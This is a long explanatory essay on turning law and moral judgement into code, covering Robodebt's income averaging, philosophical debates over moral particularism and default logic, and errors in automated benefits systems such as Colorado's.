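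Documents from the inquiry led to a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled before a trial, so no court has ruled on that claim. Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It requires the government to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of the new money as compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The same report puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

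Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their circumstances, or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028.

### How averaging creates a false debt

The following example is invented. Mia earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she has no income and draws a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by half of whatever she earns above $100 in the same fortnight:

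benefit = 500 − ½ × (earnings − 100)

This formula applies to earnings between $100 and $1,100. Below that range she gets the full $500, and above it she gets nothing.

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ½ × $900 = $450 |
| Benefit for each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit for 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |

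Averaging makes it look as if Mia was overpaid $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Both columns use the same formula, which a coder could have encoded perfectly, and only the figure for her earnings is wrong.

Averaging does give the right answer for some people. Suppose Mia had drawn the benefit all year while earning $400 and $600 in alternate fortnights. Her benefit would have alternated between $350 and $250, an average of $300, which is what the formula gives for steady earnings of $500. The two match because the formula is a straight line between $100 and $1,100. The proxy is therefore accurate for people who receive the benefit all year and whose earnings stay within that range. It can be badly inaccurate for people who move in and out of work, and many people claim benefits because they have just lost a job.

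### Which failures came from formalisation

Robodebt used an inaccurate proxy and reversed the burden of proof, and officials continued both practices despite legal doubts. These failures had different causes, and better encoding could have prevented only some of them.

Using averages in place of fortnightly earnings is a typical failure of formalisation, because the department had data on a different quantity from the one the law depended on. But people can make this mistake without a computer. Averaging predated the automated scheme, since the Royal Commission, in a passage that Beach quotes, refers to the department's past averaging practices. According to Austaxpolicy, automation reduced human investigation of the discrepancies, which would have removed one chance to notice that a case like Mia's involved no debt.

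Averaging would have done Mia little harm if the department had used it only to choose which cases to check. An official could have asked her employer for pay records and found that her benefit was correct. She would have faced a debt because the department treated an unexplained difference as money owed. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, quotes the criticism that this shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency to the recipient. Formalisation played a part, because a program needs some instruction for cases in which a payslip is missing, but that instruction could have been to record no debt or to pass the case to an official.

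Government lawyers had pointed out the conflict between averaging and the law before the scheme began, so senior officials would have learned little from a more careful translation of the statute. The decisions to start the scheme despite this advice, and to continue it after the tribunal had rejected averaging, were therefore not failures of formalisation. Witt and colleagues, writing before the Royal Commission reported, attribute the false debts to legal errors "inadvertently encoded" in the system. The programmers may have made these errors inadvertently, but that explanation doesn't fit what senior officials knew.

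A law permitting averaging would not have made the averages accurate either. If Parliament had passed one, Mia's debt of $5,850 could have been lawful, just as the law allows motion to be used as a proxy for driving. But she would still have been repaying money she had needed when she had no income.

### People use proxies too

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that people also rely on proxies. Without a tachograph, an inspector would depend on a driver's word or a handwritten log, which is easier to falsify. Legislators often choose proxies deliberately, such as a minimum voting age instead of a test of each person's maturity. The fair comparison is therefore between the machine's proxy and whatever an official would use in its place.

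Another advantage of a written proxy is that other people can inspect it. Joosten and Montoya García could find the problem with the clocks because the rounding rules are public. Anyone who knows that a system averages income can work out whom it will harm, as in Mia's case. But an official who privately suspects seasonal workers of cheating may treat them more harshly for years without leaving any record of the reason.

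This is a good reason to prefer written proxies, but inspecting them achieves little if nobody with authority acts on the result. Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet, knew that it involved averaging, though ministers who had only the written proposal could not have known. Officials had also told him that the scheme would need new legislation, but the Royal Commission found that he chose not to ask why the proposal now stated that it would not. The Commission considered it apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, yet the scheme ran until November 2019.

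People can also abandon a proxy when it plainly fails. A police officer standing beside a lorry at a red light can see that the driver is still driving. The tachograph relies only on its motion sensor and the activity the driver has selected, so it logs the wait as work.

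## Whether moral and legal judgement can be captured in rules

The officer beside the lorry can ignore the tachograph because she recognises a case its designers didn't provide for. Judges use a similar ability when a law gives an absurd result. Some philosophers have argued that no set of rules can fully describe this ability, so any encoding will leave something out, however good the coder and the data are. Their opponents reply that sound judgement must follow some pattern, which people can write down.

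### Aristotle on correcting the law

In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes equity as the correction of a law that goes wrong because it is general. In outline, he argues:

1. Laws are general statements.
2. Human circumstances vary so much that, on some matters, no general statement is right in every case.
3. Legislators therefore write for the usual case, and their laws will sometimes give the wrong result.
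4. When this happens, it is right to decide as the legislators would have done if they had known about the case.
5. So justice sometimes requires a decision that departs from the wording of the law.

Aristotle compares decisions that adapt a general law to a particular case with the soft lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. In 1889, for example, New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Most US states have since written this exception into their statutes.

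Those later laws show a limit to the argument. Aristotle describes the right decision as what the legislators would have put in the law if they had known about the case, so a correction can become a rule once somebody has thought of the case. His argument gives good reason to doubt that legislators can finish a law in advance, but it doesn't identify any case that rules could never cover.

### What a virtuous person knows

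In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell made a stronger claim about morality. He argued that people know what to do on a given occasion because they have learned to see situations in a certain way, and not because they apply universal principles. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. A virtuous person reliably knows what to do, even in unfamiliar situations.
2. If a set of rules contained all of this knowledge, anyone could reach the right answer by applying the rules mechanically.
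3. However carefully someone writes the rules, there will be cases in which applying them mechanically gives an answer that a virtuous person can see is wrong.
4. So no set of rules contains everything that a virtuous person knows.

McDowell draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Suppose a pupil who has learned to add two writes 996, 998, 1,000 and then 1,004 and 1,008, and thinks he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher can explain the instruction with another rule, but the pupil can misunderstand that one too. So even in arithmetic, understanding seems to involve more than having the right rules.

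The difficulty with this argument is that it applies to rules in every subject, including arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) remarks that Kantians would not need to worry if Kant's principle turned out to have the same status as modus ponens. Programmers would not need to worry either, since a pocket calculator adds two to 1,000 correctly whatever philosophers conclude about a pupil who is taught the same rule.

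Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who wrote that entry and defend moral principles in their own work, also question the comparison between moral judgement and seeing. People can often see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may well have rules. Similarly, a virtuous person may judge in a way that principles describe without ever consulting one.

The third premise must therefore rest on experience, about which the two sides have opposite expectations. McKeever and Ridge argue that nobody could judge reliably in new situations unless moral considerations followed a pattern, with a finite number of reasons and a finite number of conditions that affect them. Critics reply that this exaggerates how wise people are, because even good judges may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar,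 states that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality exists. But one would also expect this if a complete code were possible but very long.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, starts from how individual reasons behave. Particularists deny that morality depends on principles, and generalists hold that it does. Dancy wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, where his argument goes approximately as follows:

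1. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason at all in another, or may even be a reason against it. Dancy calls this holism.
2. A moral principle picks out a feature that counts the same way wherever it appears.
3. So there can be moral reasons without principles of this kind.
4. Sound moral judgement therefore doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of principles.

The first premise is easiest to see outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The drug stops the appearance from counting in favour of red at all, whereas a friend's contrary report might only outweigh it.

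Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone who wants to protest against an unjust law. Wiping a person's brow is considerate, which normally counts in its favour, but that counts for nothing when the person is sweating from torturing someone.

Dancy allows that a few features might happen to count the same way in every case, but he claims that morality could exist without them. This makes his position harder to refute, but it also means he hasn't shown that a list of rules must fail.

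### Principles that list their own conditions

Generalists mostly attack the second premise. McKeever and Ridge accept, at least for the sake of argument, that reasons depend on context, but point out that a principle can include the context. For example, "pleasure is good" fails when a bully enjoys hurting someone, but adding "unless it is malicious" excludes that case. Kant arguably held a similar principle, that happiness counts in favour of an act only when getting it is consistent with the moral law.

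Brad Hooker, another generalist, is among those who have proposed including the conditions in the reason itself. On this view, the reason for the act is that it would give innocent pleasure, not just pleasure, and giving innocent pleasure always counts in an act's favour.

Dancy objects that this confuses two roles. If you promised to help a friend move house, your promise is a reason to help. It also matters that nobody forced you to promise, because a forced promise might not bind you, but the absence of force isn't itself a reason to help. Dancy calls it an enabling condition. The distinction seems right, though a program could give the same verdict whichever way the coder classified the condition. The classification would affect the program's explanation, since a user who asked why she should help would not expect to see "nobody forced you to promise" listed as a reason.

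Dancy also says that if holism is true, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same thing as being non-malicious pleasure, the principle that non-malicious pleasure is good is no accident, even though it allows pleasure to count in some cases and not in others.

Many particularists deny that any finite formula can turn all the reasons in a case into a verdict. Selim Berker argues that this makes it unclear what they mean when they say that a feature "counts in favour" of an act. *Turning on Default Reasons* objects that particularism threatens to erase any deep difference between pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces, because either could be a reason in a suitable context. One response is to treat pain as bad by default, so that only its failure to be bad needs explaining. The paper argues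 that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are implausible or don't solve the problem.

### How cruelty cancels pleasure

Logicians use the word "default" more exactly, to mean a defeasible rule like those in the encodings of the Copyright Act. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) uses default logic, which reasons with such rules, to explain what reasons are, and applies that account to Dancy's argument. A default can defeat a weaker one, but it can also exclude another from consideration without itself supporting any conclusion about what to do.

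Take three defaults, where ⇒ means "is a reason for" and Out(d₁) means that d₁ no longer counts:

- d₁: the act gives pleasure ⇒ do it
- d₂: the act upsets someone ⇒ don't do it
- d₃: the pleasure is pleasure in cruelty ⇒ Out(d₁)

Suppose that the coder has ranked d₁ above d₂ when the upset is slight, and that the upset is equally slight in the last two cases.

| Case | Defaults whose conditions hold | Defaults about the act that still count | Result |
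|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a harmless joke | d₁ | d₁ | Do it |
| Holding a party that annoys a neighbour | d₁, d₂ | d₁, d₂ | Do it, because d₁ is stronger |
| Mimicking a man's stammer to amuse a crowd | d₁, d₂, d₃ | d₂ | Don't do it |

The program uses the same general rules in all three cases, yet pleasure is a reason in two of them and not in the other, as holism allows. So holism alone can't show that morality has no general rules. If the coder thinks that enjoying cruelty makes an act worse, they can add another default that counts the enjoyment as a reason against the act.

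A coder could get the same verdicts without d₃ by using a strong rule against cruelty. But the program would then list the crowd's enjoyment as a real benefit outweighed by something more important, and many people would reject that explanation. Exclusions can also have exceptions. If the guest of honour at a dinner has invited jokes at his own expense, another default could exclude d₃, so that the diners' pleasure would count again.

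### Whether the list of exceptions can be finished

Suppose a man reads his neighbour's diary for fun and the neighbour never finds out. Nobody is upset and there is no cruelty, so only d₁ applies and the program recommends reading the diary. The coder can add an exclusion for pleasures that invade someone's privacy, but only once somebody has thought of it.

Fisher and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that would require another addition. A man trapped in a television station's transmitter room is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by cutting off a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. The viewers aren't enjoying his pain, so d₃ doesn't apply to them. In a program that adds up benefits, a large enough audience would outweigh his agony. A coder who thinks the size of the audience is irrelevant has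 to either exclude the viewers' enjoyment or rank severe pain above any amount of entertainment.

Dancy describes the same process with promises. The generalist says that a promise is a reason to act, then adds "unless the act is immoral", then "unless someone extracted the promise by force". Dancy sees no obvious end to these exceptions, although he concedes that critics may eventually run out of counterexamples. But that wouldn't show that the list of exceptions was complete, because there could be others that nobody had thought of.

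The philosopher Richard Holton suggests a compromise in which each moral truth has a principle behind it, but no finite set of principles covers them all. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. People can use such a principle without listing every possible exception. A program that draws a default conclusion whenever it finds no exception acts as if "that's it" were true. This has the same weakness as treating Samira's missing immigration papers as proof that she was never settled. If an exception is missing from the list, the program still gives its usual answer, with no sign that anything is wrong.

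The length of the list also depends on its vocabulary. The default about cruelty is short because the word "cruelty" covers many different acts. A coder who wanted to replace it with things a machine could detect would have to describe teasing, neglect, humiliation and much else. McDowell and others argue that concepts like this are "shapeless", meaning that cruel acts have nothing in common except that they are cruel. McKeever and Ridge reply in their Stanford entry that even if the meaning of the word contains no common pattern, someone might still discover one among the acts. That is possible, but until someone does, a short rule about cruelty leaves the hard decision to whoever sets the atom "the act is cruel" to true.

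Default logic lets a coder add each exception to a rule, but gives no way to tell when the list of exceptions is complete. The formal work therefore doesn't settle whether a complete list exists, and generalists and particularists still disagree about it.

### Reasoning from earlier cases

Courts that follow precedent decide the case in front of them without trying to finish the list beforehand. Later courts have to respect that decision while dealing with circumstances it didn't involve. Horty has developed a formal version of this practice from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond.

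The coder describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. When a court gives some of the factors favouring the winner as the reason for its decision, the model records that this reason has priority over all the loser's factors in that case. A later court may decide either way, provided the priority set by its decision doesn't contradict those already recorded.

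Consider two invented student loan cases, in a court that asks whether repayment would cause undue hardship and must follow its earlier decisions. Ana has a chronic illness and a child to support, but she has never made a payment. The court cancels her loan and gives her illness as the ground, which establishes this priority:

{chronic illness} > {no payments}

Ben has a chronic illness too, and he has never made a payment either. But he is a qualified accountant who could earn well from home. The court can't refuse him merely because he has made no payments, since that would reverse the priority from Ana's case. It can refuse him because of his earning ability, which establishes

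{earning ability} > {chronic illness}

and contradicts nothing, because Ana had no such prospects. The court is also free to cancel his loan.

Many legal theorists describe the same practice in terms of rules. On their account, Ana's case created the rule "cancel the loan of anyone with a chronic illness", and Ben's court narrowed it by adding "unless the debtor could earn well". A later court may narrow a rule only if the new version still gives the original result in the earlier cases. Adding "unless the debtor has never made a payment" would be improper because Ana would then lose. Horty has proved that the two accounts allow exactly the same decisions. The proof helps explain how courts can be bound by rules they are allowed to change.

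The method reduces the need for foresight, but a coder still has to choose the factors.

| Factors on the coder's list | Ben's case as encoded | May the court refuse him? |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, dependent child, no payments | Illness against no payments | No |
| The same, plus earning ability | Illness against no payments and earning ability | Yes |

With the shorter list, the program would report that precedent required the court to cancel Ben's loan. Its calculation would be correct, but the list would omit the fact that distinguishes him from Ana. A single factor can also omit a difference. If Ana is bedridden and Ben has mild asthma, "chronic illness" applies equally to both. Horty has extended the model to features that are present to varying degrees, which would help here if someone decides that severity matters and finds a way to measure it.

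How the ground is worded also matters. If Ana's court had relied on her illness and her child together, Ben's court could have refused him even on the shorter list. The exact ground is often unclear in real judgments, so a coder who records it is again interpreting the law.

### No list, no computation, no machine

People who doubt that machines can exercise moral judgement often treat three different claims as one: that no finite list of principles gives the right answer in every case, that no computation does, and that no machine should decide. The arguments support some of these claims better than others.

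| Argument | No finite list of principles suffices | No computation suffices | No machine should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle on equity | Yes, for lists written in advance | No | No |
| McDowell on virtue | Yes, if exceptions keep turning up | No | No |
| Dancy on holism | Not without further premises | No | No |
| Passamonti on the halting problem | No | Tries to, for machines that learn, but fails | No |
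| A person must answer for the decision | No | No | Yes |

Even if no finite list of moral principles is enough to capture moral judgement, a program might be, although every program is a finite list of instructions. McDowell and Dancy are talking about principles that people could state and that would explain why an act is right, and a program's instructions needn't do either. With 20 true-or-false features, for example, there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and a program could look up the verdict for each one in a table. Philosophers on both sides would refuse to call such a table a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. The table would also be useless in a case where the verdict depended on a twenty-first feature.

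Training a system on examples is a more practical way to do without principles. Fisher and colleagues point out that this approach needs no complete moral theory, only enough cases with suitable verdicts. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, are now the most familiar systems of this general type. Fisher and colleagues also warn that training is error-prone, that even moral philosophers disagree about the right verdicts, and that the finished system may be unable to explain its choices. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that the task is beyond computation. Showing that would require identifying a part of good judgement that no computer could reproduce. McDowell's comparison with perception doesn't identify one, since computers recognise faces without anyone having stated the principles for doing so.

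Whether a machine should decide is a moral and political question, and the answer could be no even if the machine never made a mistake. A defendant may be entitled to a judge who can listen to her and be blamed for a bad decision. Conversely, someone could accept everything McDowell says and still let a program calculate child benefit, with an official to correct it when an unusual family applies, an arrangement close to what Aristotle recommended.

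### Where the builders disagree

Researchers who build ethical machines also disagree on these matters. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues set out their disagreements in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, but all four agree that a form of ethical reasoning good enough for many applications can be formalised. They are also extremely wary of giving machines much autonomy at present, and they hold that people remain responsible for the machines they design.

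Claiming that formal reasoning is good enough for many applications is more modest than claiming that it captures moral judgement. Stokhof (2018), in *Can Natural Language Be Captured in a Formal System?*, draws a similar distinction between linguists who treat a formal language as a model of English and those who use it as a tool for describing parts of English. McDowell's argument is a much greater threat to a formal system offered as a model of virtue than to one used as a tool for a limited job.

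Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu are the most confident of the four. They propose to choose an ethical theory and a code that falls under it, automate the reasoning with a theorem prover, build the result into the machine's operating system, and install it in a robot. They also claim as a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist. Vivek Nallur and Louise Dennis don't dispute that this follows from the definitions, which count any artificial agent capable of these steps as a moral agent, but they doubt that the definitions capture what most people mean by the term. As with the formalisation of Gewirth's argument, the disagreement is now about the premises, not the validity of the proof.

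Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also argue that machine learning alone can't automate ethics, because ethical principles are statements and a trained network doesn't contain statements. This assumes that good moral judgement consists in applying principles, which Dancy denies. Even if the assumption is right, the argument shows at most that a network's ethics aren't stored as principles, not that its verdicts would be wrong.

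Dennis, who also worked on verifying the Ethan system, is more concerned with the facts and descriptions that people feed into the reasoning. Suppose a smart home follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending harm even for a good result. In an emergency at night, the house should turn on the lights so that everyone can get out, but this uses electricity. If the coder has listed using electricity as a harm and hasn't marked it as unintended, the system will leave the family to find their way out in the dark, even though its reasoning is flawless and its theory is correctly encoded. Dennis therefore wants testing and checking even for systems whose logic has been proved correct.

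Nallur objects to choosing an ethical theory first, because several usually apply to a real problem and they conflict. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that any two of the main ethical theories appear to be inconsistent with each other, and that they themselves have no finished solution. Nallur proposes something like equity for machines. A machine could switch between methods of reasoning and sometimes break its rules, as people do when following a rule would hurt someone for no good purpose. To keep the machine predictable, he would have it follow the principle that the people affected prefer in that kind of case.

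One of his examples is a robot that lets carers and relatives see and talk to an elderly patient by video. He reports that, according to medical experts and carers, measurable facts about the patient determine whether privacy or safety should come first. A coder can write a rule for the cases where this is true. In other cases, asking the people affected may not settle the matter, because the carer may want the bedroom camera on and the patient may want it off.

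## What changes when the encoded version decides cases

Whoever programs that robot settles the disagreement between the patient and the carer before either of them has said anything. Government agencies do the same on a far larger scale when they use software to decide who receives a benefit or a fine. Parliament has enacted only the statute, so a court can overrule the encoding if it finds a mistake. But few cases reach a court. Usually a program calculates the result and the agency sends it out without anyone reading the statute.

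### From the counter to the design office

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how two Dutch agencies came to let encoded rules decide cases. Officials in the State Student Grants Department once judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on.

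The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first for tasks such as storing records and printing decisions. But a program can print decisions only from a fixed list, so automating this step forced the department to standardise the grounds for each decision and, in turn, the questions on the form. By the early 1980s, officials could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A detailed new Student Finance Act confirmed the change in 1986. From then on, a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

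Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, speeding in the Netherlands was a criminal matter, and the police officer, the prosecutor and the judge could each consider the circumstances. A new law then moved these offences into administrative law, with cameras to detect them and a central agency to collect the fines. Prosecutors could no longer reduce the fine of a driver who showed that a road sign had been missing.

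Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems. Designers decide what a vague term means and which agency's data to use. For example, the designers of the student grants system encoded an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misread those rules would have made mistakes only in her own cases.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules. They leave open whether it extends to work such as teaching, nursing or policing.

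### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

In September 2004, Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System after testing it for only 20 days in a few counties. It covers food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people with low incomes) and other benefits. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Citron reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. She found many of them in the state's own notes on software updates.

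| What the software did | What the law required |
|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to some patients with breast or cervical cancer because of their income or assets | No such limits |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction mattered only if the court had found misuse of food stamps |
| Ignored phone bills when calculating food stamps | Phone charges counted as a household expense |
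| Gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours | Students had to work 20 hours a week |

The designers of such a system also choose the questions. Colorado's system included one about whether applicants were "beggars". An official interviewing a homeless man could have used a kinder word, or found out what she needed to know another way.

Citron argues that each wrong rule was in effect a new policy. An agency that wants to change such a rule must usually publish its proposal, invite comments and respond to them. Nobody did this for the income limit on cancer patients, because nobody had decided to introduce one. The public couldn't find the limit by reading the program, because the state had not published the code.

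Software can also influence policy before anyone encodes it. Citron cites a legal aid worker who said that computer specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard and expensive to automate.

Colorado's caseworkers reviewed the results and issued the final decisions, but hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations went out. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because some caseworkers knew about the faults. They had no authority to change the software, so they typed in false data to get round them. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

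The state still uses the system. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) reports that the contractor maintaining it has cost $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), a moderately complex application could take a worker through 80 screens. A worker who has to copy data between that many screens has little time to compare the result with the statute, though neither figure shows that the system's current rules are wrong.

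### Arguing with a rule before it applies

A written rule affects no one until a person has read it and decided what it means for the case. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, argues in *Code-Driven Law* (2020) that this need for interpretation protects people. Ordinary language allows more than one reading, so those affected can argue for theirs, whereas code has to fix the reading beforehand. Laurence Diver, in *Computational Legalism and the Affordance of Delay in Law*, emphasises the time between reading a rule and acting on it, when someone can hesitate, ask for advice or object. Code removes this delay because interpretation and enforcement happen together.

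Suppose a woman with breast cancer applies for Medicaid in Colorado in 2005. If a caseworker tells her that she earns too much, she can reply that the rule for cancer patients has no income limit, and the caseworker can check the rule. If the caseworker can only pass on the computer's refusal, the woman has to appeal.

Appealing was difficult because people often didn't know what they were appealing against. Some of Colorado's notices gave no reason for the refusal, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, though its designers could have included one. In the 1980s, the Imperial College program could already print the rules it had used, so a lack of reasons is a fault of particular systems and not of encoding in general.

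The cost of proving a fault in the code is another obstacle. When US courts decide how much procedure a person is entitled to, they weigh its benefits against its costs. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to examine the program, and the claimant stands to lose $4,000. Her case alone doesn't justify the expense. But if the same wrong rule affects 500 people, $2 million is at stake. Citron argues that courts should count these other cases, because a single examination could benefit everyone affected.

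Hildebrandt and Diver are right that code removes an opportunity to object, but that opportunity is more useful to some applicants than to others. A caseworker's refusal also takes effect before any appeal, and many applicants don't know the law well enough to argue with the caseworker. Delay also harms applicants, especially those who can't pay this month's rent. An agency could restore much of the opportunity by showing people the proposed decision, with reasons, a week or two before it takes effect.

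### Who controls the formal model

Christian Herzog has a related worry about moral theories. He discussed it on The IDEA Pod's *What's wrong with formalising ethics for AI?* (2020) and developed it in an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, *On formal ethics versus inclusive moral deliberation* (2021). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral progress requires people to understand why something is right, and they gain this understanding largely by discussing it with others.
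2. A fair discussion is open to everyone affected and doesn't favour the powerful.
3. People who can't read a formal model, or have no say in its use, can't take part on equal terms.
4. The companies that build automated products choose the model, can keep it secret and can install it in millions of devices at once.
5. Formal ethics therefore tends to strengthen those who already have power, and to hinder moral progress.

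A car manufacturer, for example, can use one software update to change how cautiously its whole fleet approaches pedestrian crossings. Each driver might barely notice the change, but it could shift risk from passengers to pedestrians across a country.

A formula can also make a debatable choice look like a technical result. A daughter who receives only the home-care robot's score cannot tell that it depends on a debatable choice about how much weight to give to keeping her father's confidences.

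Herzog concedes that technology companies would be powerful without formal ethics, and that moral debate in ordinary language also favours the well educated. These concessions weaken the third step. A published weight, if explained in plain language, may be easier to challenge than the unstated judgement of a company's ethics committee. Most of the harm in his examples comes from secrecy and control of the product, and a firm could keep an informal policy secret too. He offers no data on whether people challenge formal decisions less often or less successfully than informal ones. He still accepts formal methods for putting into practice a moral consensus that people have reached through open debate and can continue to challenge.

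### The same error for the same people

Even when software and officials make the same number of mistakes, those mistakes can affect people differently. Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claimants' cases once a month for 20 months, and each gets 5% of its decisions wrong. In the first office, officials make random slips, while in the second, a single wrong rule in the program affects the same 50 people every month.

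| | Random slips | One wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People affected at least once | About 640 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions for each person affected | About 1.6 | 20 |

Most people could manage if an office missed one payment and made the next, but losing 20 in a row could cost someone their home. Applying again may help if one official made a mistake, because the next will probably get it right, but if the mistake is in the encoded rule, a new application produces the same refusal. Real officials also make systematic mistakes, for instance when a manager trains a whole team to misread a rule, so the contrast between officials and software is usually less sharp than this.

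The 50 people are also unlikely to be a random selection. Designers think of common situations first, so people with irregular lives are more likely to be in one that nobody planned for. Citron describes several such cases. New York's menu for food stamp applications had no option for certain immigrants who had suffered domestic abuse and were entitled to apply. Florida's online form didn't let relatives who were raising a child apply for cash assistance on the child's behalf. California's system refused Medicaid to foster children. Old data can have a similar effect. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) reported that errors in the state's system included using out-of-date financial information, which can harm people whose income changes but not those whose income stays the same.

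This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Citron's examples come from lawsuits, news reports and official documents, so they can't show how often each group suffers an error. Some of Colorado's mistakes, such as ignoring phone bills, affected ordinary households. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. To show that the software made things worse for people with irregular lives, we would also need the error rates before 2004 and a breakdown by type of household.

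### Officials who disagree with each other

Before automation, officials could decide cases arbitrarily. The head of the Dutch student grants department once saw an applicant arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. In another case, officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Police officers sometimes chose between a warning and a speeding ticket according to the impression the driver made. Bovens and Zouridis present ending this arbitrariness as a real achievement of automation.

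Better evidence of inconsistency comes from US asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges who worked in the same court and heard applicants of the same nationality. Since courts generally don't assign cases according to their merits, judges with many cases should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

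In a 2016 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, allowed for more differences between asylum applicants, including whether they had a lawyer. It estimated how much the same typical applicant's chance of getting asylum would vary between judges. The gap was 47 percentage points for people who applied on their own initiative and 57 for those who applied to avoid deportation. These figures cover decisions up to 2014, so they don't describe today's courts, and the auditors couldn't measure how strong each person's claim was. But differences this large are hard to explain by chance or by the strength of the claims.

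Asylum is probably an extreme case, because much depends on whether the judge believes the applicant's story. Two caseworkers calculating a food stamp payment from the same payslips have much less room to disagree. A program would also help less with asylum than you might expect from the figures. It would treat identical inputs the same way, but a person would still have to enter whether the story was credible, and the two judges in Miami might enter different answers.

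A Dutch study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson (2000) is closer to the work of a benefits office. Bovens and Zouridis cite it as showing that the legal quality of decisions rises sharply when an expert system supports the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. As in Colorado, an official at the end of the process may therefore provide less protection than expected.

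### Correcting everyone's result at once

An agency that discovers a common mistake among its officials has to retrain them and hope they remember. If the mistake is in a program, one change corrects all later decisions. The OpenFisca programmers fixed the missing overseas exception this way for every affected family, but their code ran a simulator, so the fix improved people's estimates and not necessarily their payments.

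Legislators can also test encoded rules before they enact them. The French National Assembly's LexImpact service, built on OpenFisca, estimates how a proposed tax change would affect households and the national budget. A member who wants to raise a tax threshold can see before the vote who would gain. The test can reveal consequences that members might dislike, but it can't detect whether programmers misread the existing law when they encoded it.

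Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, a paper for the OECD, argue that governments should publish an official machine-readable version of some rules alongside the text. Companies and agencies would no longer need to produce their own translations, which may conflict. Mohun and Roberts acknowledge that governments have little experience of this, and they leave open what legal status the coded version should have and how anyone would find and correct its errors.

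In May 2005 a Denver newspaper reported that Colorado's system was wrongly treating women with breast or cervical cancer as ineligible for Medicaid. Programmers could have corrected the rule for all of them at once, but they took about two years to do it. In New York, a court had to order the city to fix its software. By contrast, an official who notices a mistake in a single case can often correct it the same day, if she has the authority.

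### What a fair comparison would measure

The asylum studies measure disagreement between judges, whereas Citron's examples are errors of law. A program can be consistent and always wrong, and when two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so neither kind of evidence shows whether people or software decide better.

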